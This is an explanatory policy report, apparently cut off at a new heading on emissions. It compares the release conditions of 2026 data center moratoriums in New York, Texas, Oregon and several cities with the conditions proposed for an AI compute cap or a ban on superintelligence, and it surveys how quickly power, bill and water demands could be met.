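# When a data center freeze ends: environmental release conditions and AI safety conditions compared

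## What is a release condition, and why does it matter for pausing AI?

In July 2026 New York became the first American state to stop issuing environmental permits for large new data centers, which house the computers behind AI and most other online services. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said in *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* that the state would set standards on energy, water and air, and that "once the State finalizes these standards, the moratorium will be lifted". Nine months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had launched the Superintelligence Statement. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive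 tasks. They want the ban to stay until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

A release condition is whatever must happen before a freeze, cap or halt ends. People call both New York's data center freeze and the ban on superintelligence pauses, and some campaigners want both, but their release conditions differ. New York could lift its freeze without anyone having learned anything new about controlling advanced AI, and the ban on superintelligence could stay in place for decades after every data center has clean power and enough water. Scholars have written little about release conditions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, one of the few papers on the subject, Finke (2026) attributes this to early work's focus on the restrictions themselves.

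### Data centers, training and running a model

A data center holds thousands of servers, plus the equipment that powers and cools them. New York's freeze covers sites of 50 megawatts or more. A 50-megawatt site typically spans at least 150,000 square feet and needs that power continuously, according to *New York’s First-in-Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*, by the law firm Cuddy & Feder. The biggest AI sites are far larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned Stargate data center at 1.2 gigawatts, 24 times New York's threshold. If current growth continues, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Power use on that scale, along with the water needed for cooling, brings neighbors and utility customers into the argument.

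AI companies use data centers for training and inference. Training produces a model by having chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. Inference also uses many chips in total, because serving millions of customers takes many copies of a model.

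Data centers usually use the same chips to train AI models and to run them. The AI researcher David Krueger points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that current AI chips can train or run any model. Nobody can tell from a building permit whether a site will train models or run them.

Researchers measure both jobs in compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish two units in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the calculations in a whole training run, while FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) measures the hardware's speed. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a typical ceiling in regulatory proposals and 10^20 FLOPS as a typical limit on a cluster's capacity. A cluster running at that speed would reach the ceiling in 10^5 seconds, or about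 28 hours.

### What a freeze stops, and what a cap stops

A construction freeze, which lawmakers usually call a moratorium, is a legal halt on permits for new data centers or on building them. It doesn't affect existing data centers, so a company with 100,000 chips already running in Texas can keep training any AI model it wants. New York's moratorium excludes existing facilities and permits, as EC&M reports in *New York Imposes First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. It also isn't specific to AI. It applies to sites that provide storage, cloud computing or content delivery to third parties around the clock, according to the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026).

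So far there are only rough guesses about how much a data center freeze would slow frontier AI. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a March 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a full year of the nationwide freeze Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed might delay frontier capabilities by only months, because existing data centers would keep running and money would move into better research on the chips already available. Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental footprint and also worries about its catastrophic risks, cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a year-long ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody builds the blocked sites elsewhere. Masley adds that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and that, to his knowledge, no local block has hit one of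 them. He thinks a freeze mostly makes AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, without affecting training runs.

That seems right for a short freeze in one state. It is less true of a long national freeze, because training runs of 4 gigawatts or more would need a lot of power and floor space that do not exist yet.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that developers may use to train an AI model. It applies to the training run, not the building. Under the regime that Barnett describes, states prohibit training above a threshold, but smaller training runs can continue and anyone may keep running existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. A cap by itself therefore doesn't reduce a data center's effects on its neighbors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a proposal for a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, during which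 all compute serves customers and none goes to capability or safety research. The chips could all stay busy during that pause, and demand on the local utility might not change. Krueger wants manufacturers to stop making chips that can train models and instead build "inference-only" chips that run approved models. Those chips would still need data centers.

A fixed cap also loosens with time, even if the law stays the same. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a developer who stays under a cap of 10^25 FLOP could build what would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start by the low estimate, or 3.6 × 10^28 by the high one. Finke accepts this and writes that a compute limit will not pause AI development even if it sits below what companies commonly use. Because the cap loosens,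 Barnett's regime also restricts research that would make the threshold less effective.

### The kinds of release condition

Finke distinguishes a "relaxation condition", which raises the limit on compute by a step, from a "termination condition", which ends the agreement. The broader term "release condition" covers both and also applies to construction freezes. Six kinds of events can end a restriction.

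- A date passes. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026, separately from the governor's order, would stop new permits for sites over 20 megawatts for one year, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*.
- An agency finishes a study. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that the governor's order runs until the state completes a generic environmental impact statement, which is a study of the effects of a whole class of projects, here large data centers, instead of one project.
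- Regulators adopt rules. More than two hundred environmental groups have asked for a national freeze until regulations are in place, as the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* records.
- Someone fixes a harm. A county might, to take an invented case, refuse permits until household electricity rates fall back to where they stood before the data centers came.
- A legislature passes a law. The bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, again according to the AI Now Institute.
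- Someone judges a risk acceptable. The scientific consensus that the Superintelligence Statement demands is a condition of this kind.

Release conditions also differ by subject. An environmental condition concerns electricity supply or bills, water, emissions, noise or land. A safety condition concerns whether developers can build advanced AI without catastrophe. That depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, but some proposals also cover deliberate misuse by people.

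A pause that people want for safety reasons often has no safety condition. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter that asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". The signatories were worried about safety, but the minimum they set was a length of time. Had the labs agreed, they could have met that minimum and resumed in September 2023, regardless of what anyone had learned by then. The pause in the plan that Krueger co-wrote is also a length of time, though a much longer one, "maybe 10 years", as his co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus. A freeze that lasts only until "comprehensive AI legislation" passes can also lack a safety condition, because it would end whether or not the law included a strict safety test.

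People would choose a date as a release condition mainly because everybody can agree on when it has come. Finke judges release conditions by, among other things, their accuracy (whether they capture the real level of risk) and their verifiability (whether it is unambiguous that someone has met them), and finds that conditions that do better on one generally do worse on the other. A fixed time limit scores low on accuracy and high on verifiability. A condition that requires real progress in preparing for advanced AI scores high on accuracy and only medium on verifiability. These grades are one author's qualitative judgments, but the trade-off is hard to avoid. A clerk can check whether an agency has published a study, but experts disagree about whether a superhuman system would stay under control, and they will probably go on disagreeing for some time.

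The release condition also determines who has to act. When a one-year freeze expires, permits resume unless its supporters win an extension. If the freeze ends only when a test is passed, it continues until someone who wants to resume provides evidence that the test has been met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Superintelligence Statement, had something like this in mind when he said that the statement was not proposing a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

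### The mismatch

A restriction suits a supporter if it lasts as long as the danger that led them to support it. But it may end while that danger remains, or continue after the danger has gone.

For someone worried about catastrophe from advanced AI, a freeze with an environmental release condition can end too early or too late. New York's standards may be final in the summer of 2027, and permits would then resume even if alignment research had made no progress. If researchers instead solved alignment next spring while the state was still arguing about transmission costs, the freeze would stay in place. Finke notes that a compute cap with no release condition may also continue after the risks of AI have been dealt with. Some parties might even spend money to keep it going.

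There is reason to doubt that the environmental problems would take as long to solve as the safety ones, though they might. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into satisfying whatever condition the law contains, "irrespective of the intent behind it". If the condition is about electricity, that is what they will work on. Hochul's office already plans to make data centers pay more for their energy or supply their own, and a company that builds its own power plant has really addressed the complaint about bills, but without doing any safety research. A safety condition would direct the same money toward safety, or at least toward the appearance of it, which is why Finke's concern about accuracy matters here.

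None of this is a defect for people who never wanted the freeze to make AI safer. When the New York legislature passed the bill, the environmental coalition NY Renews (2026) said it supported the freeze because data centers use huge amounts of fresh water, pollute the air, threaten jobs and raise electricity bills. If those problems are gone when construction restarts, the freeze will have done what the coalition wanted. A ratepayer who backed it because of a utility bill would have good reason to object if the state then extended it until somebody had solved alignment. Ratepayers do face a smaller mismatch between the release condition and their goal, because New York's condition requires only that the standards be finished, and bills may not have fallen by then.

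Some supporters do not fit into just one of these camps. Masley interprets the polling to mean that most opponents of data centers object to the data centers themselves, while Krueger argues that voters want a pause on AI. An October 2026 opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, calls for both a construction freeze and a ban on superintelligence. If the freeze ended because all their demands on water and power had been met, a reader who agrees with the piece would still need the ban to address their concerns about superintelligence.

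## What has ended data center freezes, and what will end those now in force?

Three states stopped approving large data centers between July and October 2026, and by mid-November one of them, Texas, was issuing environmental permits again. Several cities and counties have also let a freeze expire, extended one, or dropped one after a lawsuit. These cases are enough to compare how officials said a freeze would end with how it ended.

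### New York: a freeze that ends with a study

Governor Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, largely out of concern about the power grid and who pays for it. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, more than 8 of them in 2025, according to the law firm Davis Polk's client note *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Foley & Lardner summarizes the order's stated rationale as the view that everyday New Yorkers should not have to pay for grid upgrades that large customers need.

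The order stops only some data center projects. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center of 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already found the application complete by July 14. Officials can refuse a discretionary permit after weighing the case. Some projects need only ministerial approvals, which officials must give to anyone who meets the listed requirements. The law firm Davis Polk tells clients that these projects "still have a clear path forward". Projects that need only their town's permission also have one. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that shares computers for AI research. The exemption for Empire AI suggests that the order was not meant to slow AI research.

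The Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, is preparing the impact statement that will end the freeze. The department must submit it together with a findings statement that gives its conclusions. The impact statement has to cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Before finishing it, the department must take public comments and hold a hearing.

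Descriptions of the freeze's length differ. Hochul's office announced a pause of "up to one year", and the law firm Anderson Kill describes a 12-month limit for submitting the final statement. Foley & Lardner finds no fixed deadline in the order, National Law Review (2026) likewise says the order sets no hard deadline for completing the review, and Davis Polk warns clients that their applications are on hold for an indefinite period. These readings can all be right, because the department has a due date but the freeze ends when it submits the documents. If the department is late, the freeze continues, so developers can't count on it ending by July 14, 2027. The department is doing the work inside an existing case about large electricity customers, in which its staff must publish a comprehensive proposal by February 12, 2027. National Law Review leaves open whether the agencies will keep to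 their timetable.

Hochul's office promised finished standards in its announcement, but according to the law firms, the order requires only the study and the findings. Some of the rules that would address the complaints are being handled separately. The Department of Environmental Conservation has 12 months to report on whether its water withdrawal rules need to change, and the Department of Public Service only has to "consider" a fund through which data centers would help pay for the grid. The freeze could therefore end before there are binding rules on either.

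The New York legislature's one-year freeze on data centers of 20 megawatts or more would expire automatically. The bill, called the Responsible Data Center Development Act, would also order a report on the industry's environmental effects within 18 months, according to National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*, so the freeze would end six months before the report was due. To protect household bills, the state would have to set new electricity and water rates that make large data centers pay for all the upgrades and price increases they cause, but those rates would not have to be fully in place until June 2030. If Governor Hochul signed the bill on the last day of 2026, permits could resume at the end of 2027, about two and a half years before the deadline for the new rates.

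The governor's order is weaker than the bill on size because it does not cover a 30-megawatt project, but it does hold permits until the study is done. State assemblymember Anna Kelles praised this feature in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, while noting that the order and the bill differ in other ways.

On December 2, 2026, New York's moratorium bill had still not reached Governor Hochul's desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). If it reaches her after the legislature has adjourned, she can stop it without a veto by leaving it unsigned for 30 days (Mintz, 2026, *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature*). A member of her staff has called the bill complicated. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed an 18-month freeze in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly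 Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

### Texas: permits resume before the audit is out

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center that wanted to connect to the Texas grid. No more projects could move forward until the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, the company that operates most of that grid, completed the directive's "comprehensive verification and audit" (quoted in Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026, *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals*).

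Texas had two freezes, which National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes. The first concerned the grid. On the day of Abbott's directive, ERCOT paused its first group study of large power users and stopped letting data centers and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on. The second began on September 21, when Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to halt permits for data centers. His letter said the commission needed to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story.

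An audit was a sensible response to the grid problem. In August the queue to connect to the grid reportedly held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centers, with a potential demand of 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record. Many of these projects will never be built, as the head of the utility regulator had already said in June. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it conditionally put 204 of them, with 66.4 gigawatts of demand, in its top tier and left 373, with 302.2 gigawatts, out of the group study. Abbott also asked for information on water use, tax incentives and effects on neighborhoods, which had drawn protests from both Democrats and Republicans.

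In October, while the permit freeze was in force, the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits for data centers were still going through. The commission suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications so that staff could check each one.

The pause ended early. On November 3 Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. On November 13 his office told the environmental commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by November 16 the commission was issuing permits again. ERCOT had answers from 93% of the 465 projects it had asked, but its full findings were not due until December 10. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* says the commission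 learned that the audit was complete. National Law Review reports that ERCOT was still working on it, which fits better with the December due date.

Abbott's office seems to have accepted much less than his letter required, since collecting questionnaires is only one stage of a review. It is unclear whether the lost election hurried the decision, and his office did not immediately answer the Texas Tribune's request for comment. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen complained that the commission had started issuing permits without showing communities the results or explaining how it would use them. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase site, according to Politico reporting cited by FOX 7 Austin.

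As of November 28, nobody had found an ERCOT notice or a regulator's order lifting the grid freeze, so it was apparently still in place. A company can therefore get its environmental permit and start work on a data center but cannot yet power it from the grid. The utility regulator plans to discuss ERCOT's findings on December 17. If Hinojosa keeps her promise of an immediate moratorium when she takes office in January, permits will stop again after about two months, this time until the legislature passes stricter rules.

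### Oregon: a date chosen to suit the legislature

In August, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek blocked the sale of 32 acres of state land in Salem to the data center developer Verrus. The following week her office announced that she supported local moratoriums and that the state "lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium". On September 8 she told every state agency to stop work on requests to use or buy state land for data centers. That pause runs through July 1, 2027, or until the governor's office or the legislature directs otherwise, according to the Oregon Governor's Office in *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*.

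On October 9, Kotek went further and directed the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) explains that most hyperscale data centers, the industry's largest class, cannot be built without those permits on public or private land. In practice, this comes close to the statewide moratorium her office had said the state could not enact.

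Kotek calls the pause "time limited" in her letter. She wants time to consider her Data Center Advisory Committee's recommendations and to leave room for reforms in the legislature's 2027 session. According to Baumhardt's *Oregon Governor’s Advisers Recommend More Regulations, Smaller Tax Breaks For Data Centers*, the committee now recommends that data centers run entirely on clean energy, stay off the best farmland and keep at least 1,500 feet from homes, schools and churches. It would also halve the length of their property tax breaks. Kotek expects legislators to pass regulations on energy, water and land within the first 60 days of the session that starts in January. They have drafted more than a dozen proposals.

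The plan is for new laws to be in place by the time permits resume, but the terms of the permit pause that OPB describes don't require this. If the legislature deadlocks, the regulator can resume issuing permits in July under the old laws, unless Kotek extends the pause. Kaleb Lay, policy director at the campaign group Oregon Rural Action, welcomed the pause but said it was not enough without new laws. Kotek herself may want a longer pause. In September she told a rally that she wanted the legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek pauses all consideration of state land for data centers* (2026).

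Oregon's pause could also end before July. Local governments in eastern Oregon, where many of the state's largest data centers are, have asked a court to lift it, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026). TechRadar's *Oregon city declares 'state of emergency' after statewide ban* reports that the city of Umatilla declared an emergency over about $6 million in revenue it expects to lose, and that it estimates the pause endangers more than $5 billion of private investment and at least 1,000 construction jobs. The city made these estimates while arguing for the pause to end, when its reserves were at a historic high and none of the $6 million had yet arrived. Still, it had already planned a police station around data center money, so it will push hard for permits to resume, whatever has happened to the state's water or electricity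 in the meantime.

### City and county freezes

Nashville's freeze ended on schedule on December 1, 2026. The Tennessee Tribune's *Mayor Freddie O’Connell Signs Data Centers Executive Order* reports that in June the mayor ordered city departments to work toward a temporary moratorium so that the city could "put proper regulations in place before any more of these things are proposed". In July the Metro Council unanimously adopted new zoning rules and, at the same meeting, approved a temporary pause on permits, according to NewsChannel 5's *Data center rules, rejected MOU*. So the main rules were in place when the pause began, and the city had the remaining months to look for gaps in them.

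Nashville's rules ban the largest class of data center throughout the county and keep large ones half a mile from homes, schools, parks and zoos. Operators must use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and get at least 15% of their annual power from renewable systems. Utilities must confirm that they can serve a site. NewsChannel 5's *New strict data center rules in Nashville* also describes a city assessment of gaps in the rules, which identified vibration, contaminants in cooling-system wastewater, and increases in background noise for more study. The rules cap a data center's nighttime noise at 55 decibels at the property line, so a neighborhood that used to have 40 decibels at night could get much louder without a violation.

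The assessment listed 13 areas that needed further evaluation. When the pause expired, community groups including the local NAACP branch and the Sierra Club were asking the council to extend it and work through those areas. NewsChannel 5's *Nashville data center moratorium ends as Metro Council advances new regulation* reports that the council held the first of three votes that day on a bill about what happens to data centers after they close. The company DC Blox was also disputing whether the July rules applied to the data center it wants to build beside the city's zoo, because it had started on the project before they passed. Residents' worries about that site had prompted much of the debate.

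Social Circle, a small city in Georgia, tied its freeze more directly to its rules. The council stopped accepting data center applications for 90 days in September 2025. In December it extended the freeze for another 90 days or until it approved changes to the development code on data centers, whichever came first, according to The Covington News' *Social Circle extends moratorium on new data center applications*. Without another extension, the freeze would end by the middle of March 2026. Approving any changes to the code on data centers would end it sooner, whether they were strict or lenient. The freeze also did not stop projects that had already applied. In November, the council narrowly approved the annexation, rezoning and special permit for a data center of 1.5 million square feet.

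The freeze's first 90 days would have run out on December 15, the day before the council's next regular meeting, so members called a special meeting to extend it. If the freeze had lapsed, developers could have filed applications under the old code.

A developer's lawsuit ended the freeze in Hill County, Texas. County officials voted 3–2 in early May 2026 to stop new data center construction outside city limits for a year, after residents raised concerns about water, electricity, infrastructure and quality of life. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court, claiming that the county had no authority to impose the freeze and had made its rights worthless. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026) reports that the county then replaced the freeze with an approval process for each project, whose requirements may still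 be onerous for developers. Those requirements may also give residents some of what they wanted, but the county repealed the freeze before this was known.

Memphis, Tennessee, has more to do with frontier AI than any of these places. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI started building its Colossus 1 data center there in 2024, has built two more in the area and has another two under construction. In October 2026 the city council rejected a one-year freeze meant to give the city time to adopt permanent zoning rules, and halted construction for 135 days instead. CBS News reports in *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* that the 135-day ordinance is meant to complement a 90-day study ordered by the mayor. If the two periods start at about the same time, the city has about six weeks after the study to turn its findings into rules.

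In the same month, however, the council in Lexington, Kentucky, voted 11–0 to extend its freeze until October 31, 2027, according to LEX 18's *Lexington Urban County Council unanimously extends data center moratorium for one year*. Two zoning proposals for data centers were due to return to the council within weeks. One resident told members that people in the city did not want data centers "now or ever". No zoning rule will satisfy him, and if enough voters agree with him, the council may keep extending the freeze even after it finishes the rules.

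### Singapore, and where the building goes

Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of concerns about energy and land, but construction continued elsewhere in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have together committed billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Pausing isn't policy*, an Asterisk essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. She expects a freeze in the United States would also lead companies to build in places with weaker environmental standards.

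Singapore is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Purser, who is arguing against a national freeze, does not estimate how much of that money would have gone to Singapore if it had kept issuing permits. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have large populations of their own and cheaper land, so the companies may well have built there anyway. The case does show that a small country's freeze did not stop its neighbors from adding capacity.

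How much relocation matters depends on the purpose of the freeze. Singapore was short of energy and land, so it is a good outcome for Singapore if companies build in Malaysia instead. For anyone who hopes a freeze will slow down AI, relocation defeats the purpose, because chips do the same work in Malaysia.

Companies can also avoid a freeze without leaving the state. Davis Polk suggests that New York clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 megawatts. The order counts facilities on the same or adjoining sites together, so it would still cover two 45-megawatt buildings side by side, but it might not cover two in different towns. The legislature's bill, with its 20-megawatt threshold, would cover the buildings in either case.

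### The release conditions compared

| Freeze | What it stops | What ends it | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, governor's order | Discretionary state environmental permits, 50 megawatts and over | Final impact statement and findings | In force |
| New York, legislature's bill | State environmental permits, 20 megawatts and over | One year passes | Not yet law |
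| Texas, grid | Group study of large power users; switching on sites of 75 megawatts and over | ERCOT's audit | Apparently in force on November 28; findings due December 10 |
| Texas, permits | State environmental permits | ERCOT "completes its review" | Ended by November 16, before the findings |
| Oregon, permits | Air and water pollution permits | July 2027 arrives | In force; court challenge pending |
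| Nashville | New data center permits | About six months pass | Expired December 1 |
| Social Circle, Georgia | New applications | New rules pass, or 90 more days | Due to end by mid-March 2026 |
| Hill County, Texas | Construction outside city limits | One year passes | Repealed after a lawsuit |
| Memphis | Construction | 135 days pass | In force |
| Lexington, Kentucky | New data centers | October 31, 2027 arrives | In force |

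None of these release conditions mentions AI safety. The studies and rules behind them cover power, water, air, noise, land, taxes and public disclosure. Utility regulators, environmental departments, planning offices and councils decide whether a condition has been met, and evaluating AI models is not their job. The national bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is an exception among proposals, because its conditions include government review of AI products before they are released.

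It is harder to say how often a freeze ends because officials have finished a study or a set of rules. Officials usually give that work as the reason for a freeze, but they seldom make finishing it the only way the freeze can end. New York's order is an exception. Oregon, Nashville, Memphis and Lexington each set an end date and hoped to finish the study or rules by then, while Social Circle set its freeze to end on a date or when the work was done, whichever came first. Among the freezes that have ended, Nashville's expired with its main rules in place and a list of open questions, the Texas permit freeze ended on a partly finished audit, and Hill County gave up its freeze because of a lawsuit. These cases, nearly all from 2026, are too few to establish a rate.

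None of them required officials to show that a harm had been fixed. This is partly because a construction freeze mostly concerns buildings that do not exist yet. Nobody can measure their noise or their effect on the water supply, so a good rule may be the most that a council can have ready before permits resume. That reason doesn't apply to household electricity bills, which existing data centers already affect and utilities already record. A state could keep its freeze until those bills had come down, but none of these places chose to.

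## How quickly can the power, water and emissions demands be met?

If a state kept its freeze until data centers had fixed a particular harm, the wait would depend on the harm. A developer can quickly promise to pay for a new substation, but in 2024 the transformer for it took two to five years to arrive. Some complaints can't be resolved by installing equipment.

### Getting enough electricity

Utilities build a grid for its busiest hour of the year, so many power plants and lines have spare capacity most of the time. A data center that runs at full power all year adds to demand in that hour, so the utility may need to build new lines and substations before it can connect the data center. Some utilities have reported waits of up to 7 to 10 years.

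A data center may be able to connect sooner if it agrees to use less power in the busiest hours. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much new demand American grids could serve this way without new power plants. The Duke University team took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid regions, serving 95% of the country's peak load, and added the same block of new demand to every hour. Whenever the total went above a region's past seasonal peak, they assumed the new customers would give up the excess. They then enlarged the block until the new customers gave up a set share of the electricity they could have used in a year.

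| Share of annual use given up | New demand the grids could serve | Hours a year with some cutback | Average length of a cutback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 gigawatts | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

In 88% of the cutback hours, the new customers would keep at least half their power.

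These estimates are large for a country whose demand peaks at roughly 700 to 800 gigawatts, but in New York and Texas they fall short of what developers have requested. At the 0.5% level, New York could take about 4 gigawatts, while published counts of requests there range from about 9 to nearly 12. Texas could take 10 gigawatts, while the projects in ERCOT's top tier alone total 66.4. The estimates also don't account for whether local power lines could carry the electricity, and Norris and colleagues warn against reading them as an accurate measure of what the system can add. They may be too low in one respect, because they leave out most of the reserve capacity that grids keep above their past peaks.

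A data center can cut back on grid power by running generators or batteries on site, moving the computing to another data center, or doing less of it. Batteries are the cleanest option for a company that won't slow its work. A 100-megawatt site would need about 210 megawatt-hours of storage to get through an average cutback at the 0.5% level without any grid power, and more for longer cutbacks. Most large sites already have diesel generators, but these emit 200 to 600 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as newer gas plants, according to *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), a report by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns for a national freeze. Federal regulators clarified in 2025 that data centers may run diesel generators for up to 50 hours a year to reduce peak demand, but the mildest case in the Duke study has 85 hours of cutbacks.

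Some grids have offered deals of this kind for years. In 2022 ERCOT set up an interim process for large customers that wanted to connect within two years, and proposed classifying those that could reduce their power use as flexible. But Food & Water Watch reports that data center operators are fighting requirements to shut down when power is scarce.

### Keeping household bills down

Utilities often set prices by the average cost of serving everyone on the grid, so when a utility spends heavily to connect a data center, some of the cost can end up on household bills. The usual fix is a tariff with separate rates for very large customers. A good tariff requires the customer to pay for its own upgrades, and to pay a minimum amount if it uses less power than it reserved or never opens, so that households aren't left paying for unused lines. New York is considering an insurance pool against the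 same risk, and developers might have to pay into it, according to EIN Presswire's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

The biggest companies have already promised most of this. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for their data centers, to pay for the grid upgrades these require, and to negotiate separate rates that they would pay "whether they use the electricity or not". Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* notes that the pledge has no binding enforcement. The White House also announced no independent audits, penalties or method for determining whether a company has paid enough.

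By late July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had joined the voluntary pledge. President Trump promised that household bills would fall. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, call it unclear whether consumers would see genuine savings and doubt that data centers' own generation will be enough to keep up with rising demand. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that ratepayers need enforceable protections instead of voluntary ones, and notes that the Ratepayer Protection Act has advanced in the House of Representatives.

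Even if every company kept its promise, bills might still rise. More demand can push up the market price of electricity for everybody, so it matters that the companies promised new generation and not just money. A data center that takes over an existing power plant's output can also shift costs onto other customers, because it may stop paying for the wires they rely on. Food & Water Watch cites an estimate by the utility company Exelon that exempting one 480-megawatt site of this kind from grid charges would cost residential customers $121 million a year, or $25.57 per household. Exelon has a reason to oppose such exemptions because it earns its money from wires, but they can shift costs in the way it describes.

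Data centers could also lower bills. A new customer that pays its share and avoids peak hours spreads the grid's large fixed costs over more electricity. Whether households gain or lose depends on the tariff terms and how much new power comes online. Residential electricity prices rose 31% between 2020 and 2025, compared with 4% in the previous five years, but general inflation was also much higher in the later period. If a state waited for bills to fall to their 2020 level, the length of the wait would depend on fuel prices and old power lines as well as data centers.

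### Using less water

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating fresh water. Closed-loop cooling reuses its water, but the heat still has to leave the building. A site that releases the heat through an evaporative tower keeps losing water, while one that uses dry coolers, which blow air over the hot pipes, loses very little. A rule that requires only a "closed loop" can therefore allow much of the water loss to continue.

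Dry cooling needs big fans, which use more electricity, especially in hot climates, and can make more noise. Food & Water Watch calls the industry's "zero water" claims clever advertising and says that closed loops commonly lose 25% of their water in a month. That leak is probably small compared with what an evaporative system uses, because a loop holds a fixed amount of water while an evaporative system consumes fresh water all day. The group's complaint about the chemicals in the loop is stronger, since operators eventually have to flush them out.

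About 71% of a data center's water footprint comes from generating its electricity and the other 29% from cooling, according to the same report. If dry cooling eliminated the cooling share but raised electricity use by an assumed 10%, the water used in power generation would rise from 71% to 78% of the original footprint, and the total would fall by only 22%. Dry cooling would still solve the local water problem if the power plant draws on a different river. To shrink the rest of the footprint, the company has to change its power source. Per unit of energy, gas plants use about 600 times as much water as wind power, and nuclear plants use about 2,000 times as much as wind.

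Developers choose a cooling system when they design a building, so a new data center can have dry cooling from the day it opens. This makes water one of the easier demands to meet, though only for water used on site.

### Cutting emissions

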